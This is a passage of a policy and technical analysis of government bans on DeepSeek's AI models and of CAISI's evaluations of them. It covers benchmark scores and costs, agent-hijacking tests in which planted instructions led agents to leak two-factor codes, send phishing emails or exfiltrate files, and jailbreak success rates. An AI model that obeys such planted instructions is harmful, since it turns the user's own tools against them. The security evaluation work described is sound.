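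An agency that wants to keep a product can request an exception, but it must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request in writing. Johnson reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order as saying "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Counted from 24 July, that window closed on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order and too early for a software company that first heard of it in October to help its government customers apply.

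DHS gives four grounds. The first two concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to companies' systems, and it collects personal information and may track users' devices. Mullin argued that employees' prompts, alone or combined with public data, could reveal useful intelligence about Americans and government programmes. Johnson points out that some of this would apply to American chatbots too, since users send text to every chatbot. The other two grounds are that the models may contain malware and that researchers found serious vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.

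Only the malware claim could justify removing a model that runs on an American company's servers, and DHS offers little evidence for it. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis written by a language model, found that the only research DHS cites on this point concerns the iPhone app. That research doesn't apply to a copy of the weights on Azure. The analysis also found no reference to either of CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny, which also read the footnotes, lists DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee's report and the iPhone study as sources, but doesn't claim that its list is complete.

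The omission is strange because the government already had the evidence that would best support so broad an order. CAISI had reported in September 2025 that attackers could hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models, a weakness that would threaten an agency wherever the model ran. The council can use secret information, so it may have considered the evaluations in private, but DHS didn't use them to explain its decision.

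A defender of the order could answer that the wide ban is a reasonable precaution and the Czech exception is too generous. A clean scan can't rule out a hidden trigger in a model's weights, and a government is a likely target for one. But this argument applies equally to the other Chinese models. Mullin named only DeepSeek, so an agency could replace it with Kimi or Qwen and still obey the order. This is partly because the law has the council consider one supplier at a time.

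### Finding DeepSeek inside other products

According to ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the order covers 102 agencies, none of which had publicly disclosed using DeepSeek's models or software in working systems. Several had blocked the app long before. Johnson notes that the Commerce Department confirmed its own block in 2025. The DeepSeek models and software that agencies still have to find are therefore mostly hidden inside products bought from outside suppliers. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (TechRadar, 2026) calls these products a major tracking challenge.

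An agency might use a small company's tool to summarise documents. If the tool sends the text to DeepSeek's API, all of DHS's concerns about data apply, and the agency could detect the traffic to DeepSeek's servers. DHS encourages agencies to monitor for such traffic until they have finished removing DeepSeek. If the tool uses R1 on Azure, the traffic goes to Microsoft and looks like that of thousands of other programs. The tool may also run on a derivative such as Cogito v2.1, and its supplier may not know where that model came from.

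The limits of the ban are unclear beyond this point. A model that another developer trained on R1's answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights. A programmer might also have used DeepSeek to write some of a tool's code, in which case the finished tool contains no AI model. The Stochastic Parrot reports that DHS doesn't define "implementations" or use the word "weights" in the order. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reads the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, which, taken literally, would include the code. An official could equally defend applying the order only to products that contain or call a DeepSeek model.

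The purchasing rules in *Subpart 4.23* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which govern orders under the 2018 law, are also broad. They cover cloud services of all types and any product or service that includes "embedded or incidental information technology", so a supplier can't avoid the rules by arguing that the AI is a minor feature. Contractors must check the government's list of orders at least every three months and report a banned product within three business days of finding one. Woollacott reports that the ban also applies to subcontractors.

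A contractor can report only what it knows. Software suppliers often list the outside code in their products, but these lists don't always include AI models, and a supplier can quickly switch models without the customer noticing. Agencies will probably have to ask each supplier directly and rely on the answer.

### Bills in Congress

In February 2025 senators introduced S. 765, a bill to bar DeepSeek from all executive agencies, a few weeks after House members introduced a similar one. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the White House budget office would have 60 days after the Senate bill became law to write standards requiring agencies to remove the "covered application". The bill defines this as the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service that High-Flyer or a company it owns provides.

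The bill's definition closely follows the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices, with High-Flyer in place of ByteDance. It suits an app with one owner, as TikTok was, but not a model that anyone can copy. High-Flyer doesn't provide the version of R1 on Amazon's servers, so the bill would probably not cover it. The DHS order goes further on this point. However, the bill would cover more agencies and be harder to reverse, since a future administration could withdraw the order but would need Congress to repeal a law. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

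### China's response

China's foreign ministry has treated the bans as political. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports that when the DHS order became public, the ministry's spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights and interests. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment.

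The ministry had addressed the main charge more directly in February 2025, when it said that the Chinese government has never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never will. That denial covers only illegal collection and storage, but the governments that banned DeepSeek mostly fear access that is legal in China. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a company could hand over a foreign official's chats without breaking any Chinese law. None of the governments has published evidence that this has happened with DeepSeek's data, and their case rests on what the law would permit.

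### Why jailbreak results don't appear among the grounds

Cisco's jailbreak test could not have prompted the earliest restrictions, because the Navy acted a week before Cisco published it and the Garante a day before. Taiwan and Texas acted on the day of publication and gave unrelated reasons. Officials who imposed later bans could have drawn on the test, but they cited only concerns about data and foreign access.

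Jailbreaks are also a poor reason for a device ban, because banning DeepSeek from official laptops doesn't stop criminals from jailbreaking it elsewhere. Agent hijacking would be a better reason because it harms the employer, but no government had published a test of DeepSeek's models for it when most of these bans began.

Governments also already had a way to ban Chinese apps. Australia had used the same kind of direction against TikTok in 2023, and Texas had banned TikTok from state devices in 2022. Both bans were based on data collection and Chinese influence over the company. Both governments would very likely have banned DeepSeek's app even if R1 had refused all 50 of Cisco's requests.

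The senators who wrote to the US commerce secretary in August 2025 raised jailbreak findings, but they were requesting an investigation, not imposing a ban. New York's governor gave censorship as one of her reasons for the state's ban, and censorship is a fault in the model's answers as well as in the service. Italy's competition authority took the official action most concerned with the quality of the answers. In June 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that the chatbot can make things up, and it closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings.

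### Effects on use outside government

Banning DeepSeek from government devices could reduce public use only indirectly, by frightening people or influencing employers. The early bans had no visible effect on public use. On 6 February 2025, after bans in Texas, Taiwan and Australia had been reported around the world, DeepSeek was still near the top of both Apple's and Google's app charts. Its later decline had other likely causes, such as slow service.

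The DHS order binds fewer people than its headlines suggest. The federal civilian workforce is roughly two million, under 1% of the US population, and Udinmwen notes that the order doesn't apply to private computers or personal use. V4.1-Flash had an 18% share of tokens on OpenRouter in the week that began as the order became public, but one week is too short to show whether companies are gradually dropping DeepSeek, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers with no government contracts. Comparing contractors with similar firms that don't sell to the government would show more about the order's effect, because a company that sells the same software to government and private customers may find it easier to remove DeepSeek from every copy than to maintain two versions.

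Government bans may explain DeepSeek's low use in Europe and North America, where many of the governments with bans are located. The availability of American chatbots could also explain it, since they are easy to get in those regions and hard to get in most of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. Comparing Italy with Spain could help separate the two explanations, because both countries had the same American chatbots but Italy lost DeepSeek's app in January 2025. If Italian visits to DeepSeek's website fell no further than Spanish ones over the following months, the ban probably made little difference beyond the app stores. Tracking firms hold the monthly figures for both countries, but none seems to have published the comparison.

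## The US government's evaluation of September 2025

The governments that banned DeepSeek in 2025 worried mostly about where its users' text went, but on 30 September the US government published tests of the models themselves. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's were easier to hijack and jailbreak and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives, and that the best of them cost more to use than one small American model that did similar work. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously made a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against the leading American models.

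### What CAISI compared

The DeepSeek models were V3.1, which had come out in August, and the older R1 and R1-0528. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and three from OpenAI: GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, of which 13 measured performance, so the other six presumably covered security and censorship. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

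Ticong reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so its tests didn't include the filter on DeepSeek's own service. The makers of GPT-5 and Opus 4 don't release their weights, so CAISI must have tested those models through a company's service, with any filters that service applied. The comparison is fair for a firm that plans to run DeepSeek on its own servers, but less fair to DeepSeek's app.

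CAISI later published the scores for eight of the performance benchmarks, in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
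| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

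NIST wrote that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. In relative terms, Opus 4 scored 22% higher than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and GPT-5 scored 84% higher than V3.1 on Cybench. On general knowledge the gap is about one percentage point.

GPT-5 was the only American model to outscore V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on science and on both mathematics sets. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that a company could download, on six of the eight. CAISI's scores therefore gave organisations that wanted to run their own model some reason to choose DeepSeek. V3.1 also more than doubled R1's score in software engineering, seven months after R1 came out.

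GPT-5's lead on Cybench is slightly inflated. When CAISI read the transcripts, it found three runs in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, and none in which R1 or R1-0528 had. Those runs could account for at most three of the 40 tasks, or 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

### How often DeepSeek's agents obeyed an attacker

CAISI tested for hijacking with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its version of the method. The agent gets simulated tools, such as an email or bank account, and an ordinary task from its user. The testers plant instructions for a second, harmful task in the material the agent reads, and the hijacking counts as a success if the agent carries out that task. CAISI had added harmful tasks of its own, including running a program from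 an unknown web address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing everyone the user was due to meet a link that an attacker could control.

Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on the US frontier models. NIST's summary gives this ratio without the two underlying rates, which matter to a buyer because the same ratio could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. If it is a simple ratio of averages, the average rate for the US models can't have been more than about 8%, since the rate for R1-0528 can't have been more than 100%.

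The rates that reporters took from the full document are for single tasks and for different DeepSeek models. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send the user's two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and that the leading US model sent none. With rates this high, the twelvefold ratio is unlikely to be a comparison of two very small numbers. CAISI called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so a company that upgraded to the newer V3.1 got an agent that was better at software work but easier to hijack.

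The hijackings took place in a simulation and had no real victims. The results may understate how easily the American models can be hijacked, because known attacks work badly on a model whose developer has trained it against them. In CAISI's earlier experiment, the best existing attack hijacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of attempts, while a new attack that CAISI developed for that model with the UK's AI Security Institute succeeded in 81%. Hijacking DeepSeek's models didn't require a specially designed attack, but one designed for GPT-5 might succeed in far more than 4% of attempts.

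Attackers can also try more than once. CAISI repeated five attacks on Claude 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If an attack works 4% of the time and each try is independent, 25 emails would give it a 64% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.96²⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. A company that gives an agent access to its email should limit what the agent can do whichever model it uses, but those limits matter much more with DeepSeek's models.

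### Jailbreaks and censorship

CAISI tested the models on overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, and the US reference models answered 8%. The ratio is about 12, similar to that in the separate hijacking test. For requests for help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses, Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. That DeepSeek range is above R1-0528's 94%, which would fit R1 and V3.1, since R1-0528 was the most resistant of the three.

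The technique was public, so the result mostly shows whether a developer had defended its model against known attacks. Cisco's stronger attack had also succeeded on a quarter to a third of requests to o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so CAISI's easier one produced a wider gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones. DeepSeek had known of the problem for months. It released both R1-0528 and V3.1 after Cisco's test, and V3.1, the later model, was no harder to jailbreak than R1-0528.

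DeepSeek could have made R1 safer. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained the model into a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. This is the developer's own claim, but it is consistent with the results of other attempts to retrain R1.

NIST doesn't list the American models in the "frontier" group of the hijacking test or the "reference" group of the jailbreak test. The omission matters most for gpt-oss in the jailbreak test. If CAISI included it, the 8% shows that an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks without a company's filter. If CAISI left it out, the test compared unfiltered models with commercial services, and some of DeepSeek's gap comes from the missing filter.

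The censorship test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to Ticong, V3.1's answers agreed with misleading Communist Party positions 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. NIST said DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such narratives as the US models, but on these figures most of V3.1's answers contained none. CAISI later reported about 26% for R1-0528 in Chinese, but it had enlarged the set of questions by then and warns against comparing the two scores.

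### Why the cheaper token cost more

NIST wrote that one US model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, for similar performance across all 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI chose a small American model to match V3.1's performance, so the result doesn't mean that American models in general were cheaper, though Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported it that way. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, misreported the 35% figure as DeepSeek costing 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents where V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs 54% more.

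The finding surprised people because DeepSeek's tokens were cheap. Price Per Token's *DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus vs GPT-5 Mini* lists Terminus, a September 2025 update of V3.1, at $0.21 per million input tokens and $0.79 per million output tokens. It lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2.00.

A customer pays for the number of tokens as well as for each one, though, and an agent uses more of them with every step it takes. At each step the software usually sends the model the whole history of the job again, including everything the model has written and every file it has opened. Suppose the history starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, and the model writes 800 tokens per step. Over 10 steps the customer pays for 110,000 input tokens (2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000). Over 16 steps the total is 272,000, about two and a half times as many for 60% more steps. At the prices above, the same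 job costs:

| | GPT-5-mini, 10 steps | V3.1, 10 steps | V3.1, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 110,000 | 110,000 | 272,000 |
| Output tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 12,800 |
| Cost of input | 2.75 cents | 2.31 cents | 5.71 cents |
| Cost of output | 1.60 cents | 0.63 cents | 1.01 cents |
| Total | 4.35 cents | 2.94 cents | 6.72 cents |

If both models need 10 steps, V3.1 is 32% cheaper. If V3.1 takes a wrong approach and needs six more, GPT-5-mini is 35% cheaper. These step counts are invented for illustration, and CAISI may have used other prices. Provider discounts for recently processed text would also shrink the effect. But Ticong gives the same kind of explanation, reporting that DeepSeek's price advantage disappeared once CAISI counted retries, tool calls and finished tasks. SemiAnalysis argued more generally in 2026 that cost per task matters more than cost per token, because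 a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them.

Ticong also attributes extra passes over the same work to DeepSeek's 64,000-token context window and slower responses. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI running the weights itself, because that limit applied to DeepSeek's own service. If the small window did add to the cost, part of the 35% came from the service rather than the model, and a customer using a host with a larger window would have paid less.

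The price comparison also went out of date almost immediately. An article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, reported that CAISI had used API prices and that DeepSeek had since released newer models with the same performance at less than half the price. If those models used about as many tokens as V3.1, their cost would have fallen from V3.1's $1.00 to less than 50 cents, compared with 65 cents for GPT-5-mini, making DeepSeek cheaper within weeks of the report. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro the next spring found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

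The finding weakens the idea that people accepted DeepSeek's faults because it saved them money. In September 2025, some developers could have paid less for a safer model. They may not have known this, because list prices are easy to look up, but comparing the cost of a finished task requires running the same work on both models. The finding also has little bearing on firms that ran V3.1 on their own machines, since they pay for processors and electricity rather than tokens.

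### Criticism of the evaluation

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results, thanked President Trump and declared that "American AI dominates". He called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk, however, CAISI called the results preliminary and said that its measurements had known methodological limitations, and that including a model didn't imply it was better than any other, on a specific task or in general. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the table, which contradicts the secretary's claim.

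Lutnick's framing could make readers suspect that CAISI shaped the tests to suit him. There is some reason for this, because the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, which will make its public record lopsided even if every test is fair. The best reason to believe the numbers is that DeepSeek, in its own paper published the same month, reported much the same weakness to jailbreaks in unfiltered R1. CAISI also later published results that suited Lutnick less well, including the low prices of V4 Pro.

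Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a "political hit piece". He develops open models without built-in refusals, so he starts from the view that refusing requests is not a model's job. Some of his objections are good. CAISI tested no Llama or Mistral model, and in Cisco's test Llama 3.1 had done almost as badly as R1. CAISI also did not test xAI's Grok, an American model that, according to MeriTalk, has a record of producing hateful text. CAISI's tests support the conclusion that DeepSeek's models were much weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that Chinese models in general were weaker than US models. DeepSeek's own comparison found Alibaba's Qwen2.5 far more resistant to jailbreaks than R1.

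His other complaints about the choice of rivals are weaker. He wanted CAISI to test old American models such as GPT-3, but a company choosing a model in September 2025 wasn't considering GPT-3. He writes that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the four rivals, gpt-oss, is open. Elsewhere he calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures.

Hartford also objects to CAISI's private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat. Private benchmarks guard against inflated scores because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but readers have to trust the tester. The most damaging results depend less on that trust. CAISI used public jailbreak prompts, and it had published its improvements to AgentDojo, so another laboratory could run a similar hijacking test. Hartford also says that CAISI gave no method for its cost claim, which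 he describes as a cost per token. The claim was about the cost of similar performance, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 report for the definition of the weighted tokens it uses to set budgets.

His main objection is that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and weights that run on a user's own machine. The article on MEXC contains a similar complaint, that the report didn't mention local installation. CAISI presented no evidence that the weights spy on their users, and anyone who concluded that they do was mistaken. But NIST's summary has no finding about data storage, and CAISI measured the models' faults on weights it ran itself.

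Hartford suggests that doubters monitor the network while running the weights, to check that nothing leaves the machine. This works for a model that only answers questions, but a hijacked agent with an email account sends the data out itself, using the tools its owner gave it. Hartford accepts part of this when he advises companies to test any model for weaknesses and put a separate filter in front of it. That advice fits CAISI's findings and would have been useful in NIST's short summary, which describes DeepSeek's models as risky but doesn't explain what developers already using them should do.

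Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp in the same week, which may have made some of the tests outdated. Most evaluations of AI models have this problem. The findings on R1 and V3.1 still applied to anyone who had already built on those models.

### Downloads and use before and after the report

NIST's summary lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind US models, but also reports the nearly 1,000% rise in downloads. Both can be true because a fast rise from a low base can still leave a company behind. CAISI's later figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

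On OpenRouter, however, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison, according to Ticong. Those four weeks followed eight months of published jailbreak results but ended shortly before CAISI published its report with the hijacking figures.

The 1,000% increase is also less remarkable given how quickly downloads of Chinese models grew overall. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open language models and found that the total for Chinese models rose almost twelvefold in the year to March 2026, from 97 million to 1.15 billion. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of these, leaving roughly 210 million for DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers together. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also observed that, by some measures, modified versions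 of Chinese models outnumbered those of the major American developers' models combined. This lead seems to be mostly due to Qwen as well, since Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new modified models in February 2026 and all Chinese models together for 70%.

After the report, DeepSeek's models were heavily used on OpenRouter, but downloads of its new weights were low. By January 2026 it had 31.1% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten most used open models, the largest share of any developer. Xiaomi, the phone maker, had 27.2%. These shares leave out closed models such as GPT-5, so they can't be compared with V4.1-Flash's 18% of all OpenRouter tokens in October 2026. Lambert and Brand found that V3.2 had far fewer downloads than is typical for a model of its size and age, while the large version of gpt-oss had 17 to 20 times the typical number.

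This split could mean that companies that host models themselves had become more cautious while OpenRouter's developers had not, but other explanations are at least as likely. OpenRouter lets developers use DeepSeek without downloading it. Anyone who did want to download a model had a new and well-known alternative in gpt-oss. V3.2 was also one of many good Chinese models by then, whereas R1 had been a sensation.

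American companies kept moving towards Chinese models. Park (2026) reports from a CNBC investigation that Chinese models' share of the tokens US enterprises used on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. Those figures cover all Chinese developers, so some customers may have left DeepSeek for Qwen or Kimi after reading about hijacked agents. But OpenRouter's American business customers did not generally retreat from Chinese models in the months after the report. In China, DeepSeek's app lost some users between August 2025 and May 2026, but people there had little reason to follow a report from the US Commerce Department.

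Monthly figures for DeepSeek alone, from July to December 2025, would be a better test, but an imperfect one, because DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half within weeks of the report. The cut would have attracted customers just as the findings might have driven others away. Comparing kinds of use would help, because the hijacking result should worry a firm whose agents read outside email far more than one that only uses the model to translate documents. Total use could have risen even if the warning had driven away firms of the first kind.

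The report gave congressional supporters of a ban a new argument. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios that he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. More than a year later, Congress still hadn't passed the bill.

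## DeepSeek V4 in 2026

When DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, researchers had been publishing its models' safety failures for 15 months. Unlike the people who took R1's app to the top of the charts, V4's customers could have read these findings first, including CAISI's hijacking results of September 2025. Those results covered older models, and customers could reasonably have hoped that V4 was better. V4 still sold quickly. On Vercel, an American platform that routes requests from its customers' software to AI companies, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

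### The models and their prices

V4 came in two sizes. DeepSeek (2026) described V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, as a rival to the best closed models, and V4 Flash, with 284 billion, as the fast and economical choice. Both can take in a million tokens at once, so they avoid the small context window that had put off R1's customers. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) lists the files at 865 gigabytes for Pro and 160 for Flash, and he thought Pro was the largest open-weight model yet. Both models have the same MIT licence as R1.

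DeepSeek aimed V4 at agents and made it work with popular agent programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Its own programmers were already using V4. The release note includes benchmark scores for agent tasks but no safety results, although hijacking does the most damage when a model is used as an agent. DeepSeek had also begun redirecting requests for its two older API model names to V4 Flash, so some customers moved to V4 without choosing it.

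Prices both rose and fell over the next five months. The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and can reuse at low cost, such as the earlier steps of an agent's job. The last column shows the price of a hypothetical million-token agent job with 900,000 tokens of cached input, 90,000 of new input and 10,000 of output.

| Model and period | New input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
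|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, at launch | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | 20.4 cents |
| V4 Pro, 24 May to 16 August | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | 5.1 cents |
| V4 Pro, from 16 August, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 19.8 cents |
| V4 Flash, before 16 August | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 1.8 cents |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 2.2 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI), for comparison | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | 18.0 cents |

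The launch prices of V4 Pro and the GPT-5.4 mini prices come from CAISI, and the V4 Pro prices after the May cut come from ChangeRadar's price tracker, *DeepSeek*. *The Nvidia Tax is Real*, a post on a Google developer forum, reported the 75% cut as permanent, but it lasted 12 weeks. When DeepSeek fully released V4 Pro in August, it introduced higher peak prices and charged half as much off-peak (DeepSeek, 2026). The peak output price listed by Yotta Labs (2026) was above the launch price.

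V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. Yotta Labs, which sells access to DeepSeek's models, says it is cheaper than V4 Flash in every price category, which is true compared with V4 Flash's August prices. But output had cost $0.28 in May, and after the September release it cost more than twice as much, even at off-peak hours.

DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4.1-Flash beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed, and from 14 September its API sent all V4 Pro requests to the smaller V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready. A firm that had tested V4 Pro's security in August would have had to test V4.1-Flash as well, but might not have noticed the change because its software could still request V4 Pro by name.

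Customers could use V4 without DeepSeek's servers from the day of its release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that two widely used free programs for serving models could already run V4 Pro on Nvidia chips that day. By June they estimated that serving it on Nvidia's GB300 systems cost $0.156 per million output tokens, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's price after the May cut. The estimate is a best case on some of the most advanced hardware, but it suggests that American hosts could match DeepSeek's prices and still make money. Running the models privately became harder with V4.1-Flash, for which Yotta Labs puts the practical minimum at a server with eight processors, compared with two for V4 Flash.

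### CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May, a week after the release. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

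| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | not tested | 46 |
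| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets. All four models scored above 85% on those sets and on GPQA, which left little room to tell them apart. The large gaps were on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public, and on two benchmarks CAISI built, the private PortBench and a cybersecurity set.

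To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use when students answer different questions. It estimated a difficulty for every task and an ability for every AI model, then calculated the chance of success from the gap between them. On this scale, each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scores 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The margins of error for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini overlap, so CAISI couldn't clearly separate those two.

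CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report gives a gap of about two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek picked the ones in its report, while CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results, so CAISI's estimate is the better guide. The eight-month gap matters less to customers than it sounds, because someone who bought V4 Pro in May got roughly the ability of the best model in CAISI's 2025 comparison.

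CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well and didn't cost much more per token. The comparison covered tasks that both models solved, on seven of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4 Pro's new input cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini's at launch, its cached input cost a fifth as much, and its output was 23% cheaper, so which model was cheaper depended on the mix of tokens in each task.

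These figures were out of date within a month. The May cut applied to all three prices, so if V4 Pro kept using the same number of tokens, it became about 65% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini even on its worst benchmark (1.41 × 0.25 = 0.35). The August rise removed most of that advantage at peak hours, when the example job cost about as much as it had at launch. A job with 95% cached input and the same output would have cost more than at launch (13.4 cents, up from 11.8), because the peak price of cached input was three times the launch price.

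### What a buyer could learn about security

CAISI's published evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost. Unlike CAISI's 2025 report, it has no results for jailbreaks, hijacking or political censorship. A company deciding whether to let V4 read its staff's email therefore had to test how easily an attacker could hijack the model, or guess from CAISI's results for older DeepSeek models. Those results are a weak guide to V4, since in 2025 the newer V3.1 had turned out less secure than R1-0528.

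An outside test of jailbreaks came ten days later. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request sent through DeepSeek's own API, but 98% to 100% of the jailbreak attacks succeeded despite any filter DeepSeek had there. The perfect refusal rate looks like progress, since R1 without its filter had given unsafe replies to a quarter of plain questions in DeepSeek's own test, though the questions were different. It also makes the weakness easier to miss, because a manager who tried a few dangerous requests would have been reassured.

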